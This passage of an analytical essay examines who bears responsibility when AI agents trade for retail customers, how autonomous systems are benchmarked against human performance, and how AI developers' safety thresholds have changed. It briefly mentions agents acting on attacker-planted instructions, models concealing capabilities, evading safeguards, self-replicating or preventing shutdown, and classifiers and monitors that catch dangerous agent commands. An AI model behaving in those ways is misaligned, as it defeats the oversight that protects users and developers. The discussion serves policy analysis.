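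Brokers differed in what they let agents trade. According to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), agents could already trade options and cryptocurrencies on retail platforms by July. Robinhood had started with stocks alone but had promised to add both.

In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app. Customers can choose among models from several AI companies, including OpenAI, and they approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. A planned feature called Loops would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents, and those agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 daily uses per account, but looking up a price counts as a use, so the number of trades must be much smaller.

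Robinhood turns approvals on by default, which is more cautious than Claude Code's auto mode. Customers may also read a request to spend $2,000 of their own money more carefully than a developer reads a shell command. But a customer who wants an agent to trade overnight has a reason to turn approvals off, and Robinhood hasn't published how many customers do.

### What the disclaimers cover

Robinhood's terms put nearly all the responsibility on the customer. Robinhood warns that agents can make errors, misread instructions and behave unexpectedly, and that customers could lose their entire investment. All investment decisions count as the customer's, even trades the customer never saw beforehand. Robinhood says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

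That wording suits a customer who brings an agent from elsewhere. It fits less well now that Robinhood offers agents in its own app, but the product page for those agents, *Put institutional power to work*, repeats it. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an early version, is more precise about who supplied each part. An outside company supplied the language model, and Robinhood supplied the tools, skills, interface and connection to the market. The agreement did not cover customers, but it shows how much of a working agent can come from the broker.

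According to the launch announcement, support staff can also review what the customer asked for and what the agent did if a trade looks wrong. This access is useful for settling complaints, and it makes it harder for the broker to argue that it can't see the agent's behavior at all.

FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, has been more cautious about agents inside brokerage firms. In January, Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer, listed the risks in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that an agent might exceed its user's authority, or reason through so many steps that nobody could later explain the result. His post created no new requirements. Almazora (2026) reported on December 7, in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, that FINRA's next annual report suggested that firms keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification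 systems, keep detailed logs and decide who can shut an agent down.

That advice appears to concern the agents that firms use themselves. If so, a cautious broker would keep its own agents away from the trading system while letting customers' agents place orders through it every day. This makes some sense because a firm's agent could endanger every customer's money, whereas a customer's agent endangers mainly one account, but customers are much less likely than firms to have a compliance department.

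### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On June 23, seven House Democrats sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions and asked for answers by July 31 (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Several questions were about past events, such as whether the SEC had consulted the brokers or formally approved any launch. The others were mainly about four subjects.

The lawmakers asked what liability AI developers have when their agents trade for ordinary investors, and whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties. One of those duties, under Regulation Best Interest, is to act in a customer's best interest when recommending an investment. This duty applies if an agent's choice counts as the broker's recommendation, but probably not if the agent is just a tool the customer brought.

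They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, as people who trade or give advice for a living generally must. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or procedures for approving trades. Their remaining questions were about agents that act on invented information or on instructions an attacker has planted, and about herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once.

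The letter urged the SEC to return to the issues in a 2023 proposal on brokers' use of predictive software, which the agency withdrew in 2025. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by August 13, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The SEC hasn't issued a rule specifically for agentic trading either. The lack of a reply may be weak evidence about the questions themselves, since agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or never.

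The nearest thing to an answer came before the letter, in a May speech. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) said that the SEC wouldn't dictate which models firms use and that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy." That principle clearly covers a broker that uses an agent to manage customers' money. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) had already warned such firms that existing rules make this risky without meaningful human review. But as elmerdata.ai points out, it is unclear who "deployed" an agent when the broker provides the account, an AI company provides the model and the customer connects them.

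### Whether the customer's choice settles it

Brokers can reasonably argue that customers are responsible for their agents' orders. People who manage their own investments have always been free to follow a newspaper column or a relative's advice, and the broker who carries out the order isn't responsible for that advice. Robinhood takes this view of agents. It told Roberts that hosting them isn't financial advice, and compared an agent's suggestions and actions to a customer asking the internet or a friend.

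Brokers also can't realistically audit every model that a customer might connect. If the law made them pay for every bad trade, they would probably ban agents, and some customers would then give an agent their password. Robinhood says customers were already using workarounds and unofficial connections, which are less safe than an official connection with a separate account.

Critics can answer that a friend who gives a bad tip doesn't place the order. The broker built the connection that turns a model's output into a trade, and in Robinhood's app it also chose which models to offer. It may also profit from the trades. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, and a co-author note that a broker paid per transaction has an incentive to support an agent that can trade around the clock, since it will probably trade more than a customer with other demands on their time. They suggest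 that brokers consider whether supporting an agent implies approval of it.

The customer's choice seems a good reason for the customer to bear ordinary investment losses, such as when an agent follows its instructions and buys a stock that falls. It is a weaker reason when an attacker fools the agent or the broker's own tool misreports a price, because the customer didn't knowingly choose those risks and can't easily reduce them. A firm in the chain can reduce them, and Knight's case suggests that naming that firm beforehand works better than arguing about it afterwards.

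The market access rule already makes a firm responsible for checking orders before they reach an exchange, and a disclaimer between a broker and its customer doesn't remove that duty. But retail brokers often pass stock orders to large trading firms instead of sending them to an exchange, so the required check may take place at a company that doesn't know an agent was involved.

### Trades that nobody intended

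Responsibility for manipulation is harder to assign than responsibility for an ordinary loss. Spoofing is illegal because the trader intends to cancel the order when placing it, and Sarao's instructions to a programmer were part of the evidence of his intent. A customer who tells an agent only to make money may not have intended to spoof, even if the agent discovers that placing and canceling orders is profitable. Lawyers writing on LexBlog point out that many rules against fraud and manipulation presume a human state of mind. The CFTC has held firms responsible for their algorithms before, but it hasn't explained how the intent requirement applies to an agent that devises its own orders.

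Robinhood's employee test agreement made the tester fully responsible for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it." A contract like this can determine whether the broker or the user pays, but a prosecutor who has to prove intent must still do so.

Developers' legal position is equally uncertain. American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for Sarao, with helping him spoof. The jury couldn't agree, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people is further removed from any one trade than Thakkar, who had written a specific feature for one trader, so a similar criminal case against it would presumably be harder to win.

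### When similar agents sell together

Herding is the risk that a customer's consent addresses least, because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose 100,000 agents each hold $500 of a small company's shares, and each has a 1% chance of deciding to sell in a given minute. If they decide independently, about 1,000 will sell, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. If they all run on the same model and react to the same news in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none of them sells and a 1% chance that they all do, which would put $50 million of shares on the market in a minute.

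Each agent has the same 1% chance of selling in either case, so examining agents one at a time would reveal no difference between the cases. The pre-trade checks wouldn't help either, because a $500 order is far below any sensible limit. Sharing the same model and similar instructions could be enough to make agents sell together without communicating, although Roberts also raises the possibility that they communicate.

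Older trading programs have caused similar problems, and elmerdata.ai cites two cases. Portfolio insurance, an automated strategy of selling as prices fell, worsened the crash of October 1987. In August 2007, investment funds with similar computer models lost money when they sold similar holdings at once. Nobody has yet shown that retail AI agents herd. Customers give them different goals, choose different models and hold different stocks. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy whenever a stock drops 2% in a day. Many agents following it would slow a fall, at least until their money ran out.

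Price bands and market-wide halts are the best existing protection because they respond to price regardless of who is trading, but they were designed for regular trading hours. Robinhood already offers overnight trading on weekdays and plans to add weekends, and Loops would let agents trade while their owners sleep. Containing an overnight sell-off would depend on whatever limits the overnight trading venue had set. Fewer buyers would be around, and few customers would be awake to disconnect their agents.

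A regulator could test for herding before it happened by giving the same news to many copies of the popular models, under a realistic mix of customer instructions, and counting how often they made the same trade. To detect it in the market, the regulator would need each order to carry a label showing which model placed it. Without these labels, a regulator investigating a sudden fall in prices would see thousands of small orders from different customers, who had each agreed to be responsible for their own.

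## Which human the machine should be compared with

A price band limits a trading program's orders whether or not the program trades better than a person. In the other three fields, companies have justified autonomy largely by comparing their systems with people. Anthropic compared auto mode with average users of Claude Code, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, and Meta compares its models with its own reviewers. A system can be better than one person and worse than another, so a claim that it is "better than a human" is incomplete unless it specifies which human.

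### A car that beats the average driver

Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year. Sober, attentive drivers cover 90 million of those miles and have one injury crash per million. People who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones cover the other 10 million and have 11 per million. A self-driving car would have 1.5 per million on any of these trips.

| Who drives now | Miles | Injury crashes now | Injury crashes if the car took over |
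|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, attentive people | 90 million | 90 | 135 |
| Drunk, exhausted or distracted people | 10 million | 110 | 15 |
| Everyone | 100 million | 200 | 150 |

The car crashes 25% less often than the average driver and 50% more often than the careful one. Both figures are correct, so its maker could advertise the first and an opponent could publicize the second.

If the car replaced every driver, the city would have 50 fewer injury crashes a year. But if only careful people switched to it, crashes would rise. The number of crashes would stay the same if drunk, exhausted or distracted people would otherwise have driven one in 20 of the miles the car takes over. A robotaxi waiting outside a bar at 2 a.m. probably exceeds that share easily, but one that mostly carries morning commuters might not. So even someone who cares only about total injuries can reach the wrong conclusion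 by comparing the car with the average driver, because the people who switch may not be average.

### Britain's three candidates

Britain has spent years deciding which human driver a self-driving car should be compared with. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards in a joint report in 2022. A self-driving car could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The invented car would meet only the last standard. Read literally, the no-fault standard is the strictest, since a fleet driving millions of miles would have to avoid ever causing a crash.

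Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much. Some thought all three standards were too low. The commissions concluded that the acceptable level of safety was essentially a political question for ministers.

Later in 2022, the government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, and 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% against. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), officials produced these figures by reading 66 open-ended responses and judging whether each was supportive. The percentages work out to 37 for, 26 against and three neutral, so reading five supportive responses differently would have removed the majority. None of the opponents thought the standard was too strict, so the 39% isn't evidence of demand for an easier one. Some wanted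 a higher standard, and some thought the proposal was less demanding than the government intended.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that the cars make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. If the invented car replaced every human driver, it would achieve the second aim but not the first. A car can also achieve the first but not the second. Suppose a car exactly as safe as a careful driver took over 10 million miles of careful driving and, by making rides cheap, added 2 million miles that nobody would otherwise have driven. The city would then have 12 crashes on those trips instead of 10.

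### Whether a higher standard can be measured

On June 17, 2026, the government published draft principles for consultation. The Act allows a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, but the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes one equal to it. The department argues that this is already above average, because the average includes drivers who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated.

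Industry respondents had objected that a higher standard would be unrealistic, impossible to measure, and inconsistent with a planned United Nations regulation that also uses the competent and careful driver as its benchmark. The department largely agreed, adding that extra requirements would probably delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them.

The objection about measurement applies almost as well to the standard the department chose, which weakens it. In a companion document, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department summarizes 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. A few respondents argued that "careful and competent" isn't an objective measure, and that court cases on dangerous and careless driving don't supply one. Others suggested ways for a car to exceed that standard, such as reacting faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable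 for a person, which an engineer can measure on a test track. The arguments about delay and international rules are stronger, but they are reasons to accept a lower standard and don't show that a higher one is impossible.

### Testing behavior instead of counting crashes

The department also considered a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest few percent of them. It decided against one, mainly because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. In any case, a crash count would be available only after the government had authorized the car.

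The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe behavior an assessor can test beforehand, such as keeping control, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. For example, an assessor could send a dummy child out from between parked cars and see whether the self-driving car had already slowed down. Two British agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework for self-driving cars.

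For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. Researchers could recruit such people, test them in the same situations as the car and compare the results.

A car could still pass every staged test and fail in a situation nobody staged. The department expects cars that behave carefully to be as safe as careful drivers. The government must check the fleet's performance every year, but that expectation remains an assumption until the cars have driven enough miles to test it.

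The tenth principle could matter most to companies that advertise their crash records. It says that driverless cars should be compared, in similar places, with British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. American comparisons usually involve a different group of drivers. Walford (2026), in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The invented car also beat human drivers in general, so a large margin over them is encouraging but doesn't by itself meet the British test.

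### What 84 people understood by "careful"

The department commissioned six workshops with drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. According to its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 38% of participants considered the careful and competent driver a reasonable benchmark before the workshops, and 73% did afterward. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, since the share who said no fell only from 17% to 11%.

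People accepted the benchmark once they understood that it was above the average driver, which the organizers had illustrated with a graph. But they disagreed about how far above. Some wanted it to mean the top 5% of drivers, while another participant thought half of British drivers already met it. The researchers recommended telling the public that it means only the very best drivers. The department's explanation sets a much lower standard, since it mostly excludes drivers who are careless, impaired or distracted. In the invented city, the remaining drivers would account for 90% of the miles driven. Some participants may therefore have approved a stricter standard than the government is proposing.

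People also misjudge how safe the average driver is. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by DG Cities, a company that helped run the workshops, reports that 92% of people in a survey underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on British roads each year. Their average guess was less than half the official figure. Someone who believes ordinary driving is twice as safe as it is will take "safer than the average driver" to be a bigger promise than it is.

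### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on September 9. The next day, the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), supporting the draft but asking for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. The request suggests industry isn't satisfied with the phrase "careful and competent" on its own either.

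In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee said in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that it was not convinced that companies' safety claims, which come from American cities, would hold on London's complicated streets. Britain also has some of the world's safest roads, so its average driver is probably harder to beat than an American one. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent before the government can permit a driverless passenger service there, and the committee wants the authority to judge applications against local policies on safety, congestion and access.

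The standard's two requirements, care and competence, can also conflict. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Christian Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. The test car was being careful, but a competent driver would have driven on. Test cars in London still had safety drivers then.

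The government had not published a response to the consultation by early December. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarizes committee papers, reports that the full set of rules should be ready by late 2027.

### The person who gets replaced

The argument for comparing a machine with actual people is that it replaces them. If the invented city rejects the car because careful drivers are safer, its drunk drivers stay on the road, since no regulator can supply 100 million miles of careful driving instead. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's use of the typical user and Meta's use of its existing reviewers.

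The argument for comparing the machine with a careful human is that people often perform badly for fixable reasons. Respondents to the British call for evidence listed tiredness, stress, hunger and illness among the things that make capable drivers worse. One respondent in 2022 suggested comparing self-driving cars with an average driver in a modern car with driver-assistance features. The department cites evidence that automatic low-speed emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes by 38%.

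The invented city could try alcohol locks and phone-blocking software before it buys any self-driving cars. If these turned half of the dangerous miles into careful ones, the average would fall from 2 injury crashes per million miles to 1.5, the same as the car's rate. The city would miss this if it compared the car only with drivers as they are now. But the possibility of making human drivers safer is a good reason to hold out for a better machine only if someone is going to do it.

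For coding agents, the comparison should specify how many approval requests the human sees. Paid testers in Anthropic's trial caught about 14% of planted dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%, but the testers were answering a long series of prompts. Suppose a careful developer who saw three clearly explained requests a day would catch 95%. Auto mode would still be the safer default unless more than about 93% of users were that careful. Such a group may not exist, since the testers did poorly even early in their sessions. Careful drivers are much easier to find, because most people are sober and attentive on most trips.

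In moderation, the company that owns the model also decides how well its human reviewers can do. Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than its reviewers. Suppose reviewers who get 30 seconds for each post are wrong in 10% of their removals, and reviewers who get two minutes are wrong in 5%. A model that is wrong in 8.7% of its removals makes 13% fewer mistakes than the hurried reviewers but 74% more than the unhurried ones. Meta could fairly reply that it can't afford four times as much reviewing for every post. It could probably afford it for appeals, which are far fewer, so it may be right to compare the model with hurried reviewers for first decisions and with unhurried ones for appeals.

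Whichever human a company chooses, outsiders need to know the conditions that person worked under. For Meta's reviewers, that would include the time allowed per post, the languages they read and how they were trained.

### When the comparator gets worse

A rule such as "at least as safe as the average user" sets a standard that rises and falls with the user's performance. Suppose people who review an agent's commands catch 40% of the dangerous ones. Their company hands most of the work to a classifier that catches 60%, which passes the rule in an honest comparison. The reviewers now see few commands, pay less attention and lose practice, and after two years they catch only 15%. The company then proposes a cheaper classifier that catches 30%. An equally honest comparison under the same rule approves it, because it catches twice as many dangerous commands as the reviewers do, even though it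 misses 70% of them and the old classifier missed 40%.

If Mitchell and colleagues' argument that oversight degrades the overseer proved true of agents, this would be a general problem. The comparison also depends on when people are measured. Testers in Anthropic's trial caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, so a classifier with a catch rate in between would do worse than people at first and better later.

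A standard based on the human average would also shift with who buys robotaxi rides, even if no one's driving changed. Suppose robotaxis take over half of the careful miles in the invented city. The remaining human drivers have 155 injury crashes in 55 million miles, so their rate rises from 2 per million to 2.8. A new car with a rate of 2.5 per million, which would have failed before, now beats the average. If the robotaxis had taken over half of the dangerous miles instead, the human rate would have fallen to about 1.5, and the new car would have missed the standard by more than it did originally.

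A regulator could avoid this by measuring people before the machines arrive and keeping that figure. But a frozen figure can become too easy to meet if human driving improves. Britain aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% from 2022–2024 levels by 2035. If it succeeds and people drive as much as before, a car that only matched the earlier average would be nearly three times as dangerous as the 2035 average. Using the stricter of the frozen and current figures would prevent both problems.

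Describing the comparator by skill also helps. One driver at the Leicester workshops worried that companies would try hard at first, and then "things start getting diluted over the years." If the comparator were a person who qualifies to train as a driving examiner, the standard wouldn't fall just because ordinary drivers got out of practice. Someone would have to lower the entry requirements, and people who disagreed could object.

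## How to tell learning from erosion when a criterion changes

If a regulator lowered the skill it expected of a careful driver, people who noticed could still disagree about whether the change was an improvement. Asking whether the regulator acted in good faith wouldn't settle the disagreement, because people often shift their standards without meaning to.

### Standards that shift in good faith

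In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine practitioners graded a language model's attempts to pick out named people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted new criteria when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

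The new criteria look like learning, because the practitioners had found faults that they weren't checking for. The move from "all" to "most" is harder to classify. The original rule was too strict if a stray common noun does no harm, but if it does, the practitioners had lowered the standard to one the model could meet. The same five people made both kinds of change in sessions of about an hour, so sorting graders into honest and dishonest ones wouldn't have separated learning from erosion. Refusing to change a standard can also produce mistakes, as when one participant failed some answers that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

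Who revises the criterion may also matter. *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Szymanski et al., 2024) looked at how criteria changed once people had seen a model's output, and recommended involving experts from an early stage.

Standards can also become stricter by accident. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while the researchers gradually cut that share to 6% for another. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning people about the change nor offering them money to be consistent prevented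 this. The same pattern appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

Overseers may treat smaller mistakes as serious once large ones become rare. If they do, a dispute could continue for years while the system improves, without anyone noticing that the meaning of "serious" has changed.

But the effect can reverse. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that people who were told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to identify a rare target. In real oversight, tiredness may matter more than either effect, as it may have for the testers in Anthropic's trial.

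### Five tests

Five questions can help separate learning from erosion after someone changes a written criterion. They are a new proposal, and nobody has checked them against a large set of cases where the right answer is known.

1. *Timing:* did the new criterion come out before the decision that relied on it? People who already know a system's results can write a standard that it will pass.
2. *New failures:* does the new criterion catch failures that the old one missed? This is closest to the definition of learning, which also covers dropping a useless check.
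3. *Old measure:* does anyone still report results under the old criterion? If so, outsiders can see whether the system improved or only the score did.
4. *Beneficiary:* who gains from the change? Useful changes often benefit the people who make them, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it indicates how much other evidence to ask for.
5. *Direction:* do the criteria ever tighten as well as loosen? If changes were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would all loosen the standard only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). An organization could hide a large loosening among trivial tightenings, so the size of each change matters too.

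### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

AI developers' own thresholds for dangerous autonomy are a difficult case for these tests, because the company that revises a threshold also builds the models it applies to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Anthropic's online log of updates give the history of the policy's main autonomy threshold.

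| Version | What would count as dangerous autonomy | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model can copy itself and adapt without help | It wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-copying only prompts more testing; a new threshold covers models that significantly advance AI development | Self-copying at the original level wouldn't call for stronger safeguards |
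| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | To clarify which abilities need extra safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out that the wording was unclear |
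| 3.4, July 2026 | A steady or slowing trend doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold is for the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Under the policy, progress has doubled when one year brings the gains of two normal years. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled if a single year brings that much. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

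The same numbers can illustrate the July change. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, half the normal rate, and that the tools brought it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold met, because the trend is flat and may stay flat. That reasoning makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but less so if the danger is that people lose track of research that AI does for them, which could happen on a flat trend too. The policy covers part of that second danger separately, under AI systems that could sabotage important work.

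Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of July 15. The new wording in Version 3.4 took effect only a week before that, on July 8, when Anthropic presumably had a rough idea of how fast its models were improving.

A week matters here because the result was close enough for a small change in the definition to decide it. Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both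 organizations leaned toward thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. With a ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two.

Two other episodes are clearer. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy before updating the policy, although it believed the new tasks were a stronger test. On November 10, 2026, it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold's wording, by then four months old, already allowed Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress.

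*New failures.* We have no list of disasters caused by automated research to check the threshold against. The closest evidence is a late warning, and Anthropic has acknowledged at least one. Zinner notes that Anthropic added in a November 2 filing that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterward. Counting expected progress could catch the next one earlier, while excluding flat trends catches nothing new.

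Anthropic also dropped a threshold that its models were approaching. On February 10, it said its latest model could not yet automate entry-level research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Its standard tests had become too easy for the models, so its conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the company's case for very low risk inadequately supported. Two weeks after the February 10 statement, Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

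Although this looks like removing a threshold just before crossing it, Anthropic kept, and in some ways extended, the work that the threshold would have triggered. Crossing it would mainly have required Anthropic to write an analysis of the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic now has to publish a broader risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed any threshold.

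Anthropic keeps its earlier policies online and logs its reasons for changing them, so the history is unusually easy to follow. Readers can look up the old rule in this archive, but they can't tell from it whether the newest model would break that rule. To show that, each risk report would have to compare the latest models with both the entry-level threshold and the original self-copying threshold.

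One test is who benefits from the change. Crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory if the public risk report omits important information, so a narrower threshold can spare Anthropic some scrutiny. But before it considered the threshold met, Anthropic let METR review the relevant section. The November announcement is harder to interpret. It created new duties for Anthropic, but it appeared in a prospectus. Companies have legal reasons to disclose risks there, and investors may welcome faster progress.

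*Direction.* Anthropic has tightened its policy several times. It added the research threshold in 2024, and in 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It has also loosened the policy. In 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. In July 2026 it went from sharing fully unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff to sharing them with at least 200 employees.

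### The pledge to pause

The largest loosening was in what Anthropic would do after a model crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with plans for the company and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

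Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused by themselves, the least careful ones would set the pace. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in a blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

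Anthropic's argument could be right, but the change doesn't count as learning from failure. The company says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," so the old pledge hadn't caused the harm that Anthropic gave as its reason for removing it. A promise to pause is also supposed to be inconvenient, since nobody needs a promise to do what is easy. This change looks more like erosion than any of Anthropic's other revisions. Someone who followed only the definition of the threshold would have missed it, because the definition was becoming more precise while the consequences of crossing it became weaker.

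### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a "living document" for tracking catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023) and revised it in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. Under the revision, OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder.

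AI self-improvement met all five criteria. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the ability to conceal capabilities, evade safeguards, self-replicate or prevent a shutdown became a topic for research instead. Requiring a danger to be measurable keeps a company from setting thresholds it can't apply. But this requirement fits concealment poorly, since a model that hides its abilities well is dangerous partly because nobody can measure them.

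The revision does poorly on the old-measure test because OpenAI stopped distinguishing "low" risk from "medium." Outsiders can no longer see when a model moves from one to the other before it reaches "high."

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had ruled out anything above "medium" before. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI still promised to hold back very capable models until it had built sufficient safeguards. But the clause about rivals lets OpenAI lower its standard because a competitor has released a risky model, even if OpenAI has learned nothing new about its own. Experts were divided, and some praised the company for publishing the update at all.

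The blog post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to run at five times its normal speed for several months. At that speed, seven months would bring nearly three years of normal progress before anyone had to react. The post also objects that "several months" is undefined and that OpenAI judges the result itself. The framework's second trigger, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, could come sooner but is no easier to measure. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI admitted four outside organizations, including METR, in November 2026 to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This weakens the general complaint that OpenAI judges itself, but not necessarily the complaint about how it judges self-improvement.

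Astra was the first model OpenAI put in the critical category for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, explains that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold passes the timing test, since OpenAI had published it long before any model came close. The response fails the test because OpenAI had to work it out while training the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 text, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't specified what it would do at the critical level.

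The measures OpenAI worked out were demanding. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and a larger training run that was still on hold in August. OpenAI had previously monitored only the training and internal use it considered riskiest. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do.

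OpenAI wrote these rules late, but they look like learning because they cover activity that the old ones missed and place a heavy burden on the company. Late publication is much more suspicious when a company relaxes a rule than when it tightens one to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to include the new safeguards, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

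### One change from each field

The same tests give mixed results for coding agents, self-driving cars, content moderation and trading.

| Test | Coding agents: Anthropic judges auto mode against the average user (August 2026) | Self-driving cars: California adopts new incident measures (April 2026) | Moderation: Meta requires more confidence before removing posts (January 2025) | Trading: exchanges revise price bands after the August 2015 halts |
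|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Published with the decision | Published first | Announced first | Published first |
| New failures | Catches many dangerous commands that people approve | Catches stalled cars that block traffic | Fewer wrongful removals, but more graphic content | Fixes problems with reopening prices |
| Old measure | No figure for careful reviewers | Collisions yes, takeovers unclear | Still reports how common graphic content is | Trading halts remain public |
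| Beneficiary | Anthropic and most users | Emergency crews and other road users | People who post, and Meta | Investors generally |
| Direction | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Likely reading | Learning, but a conflict of interest | Learning | Undecided | Learning |
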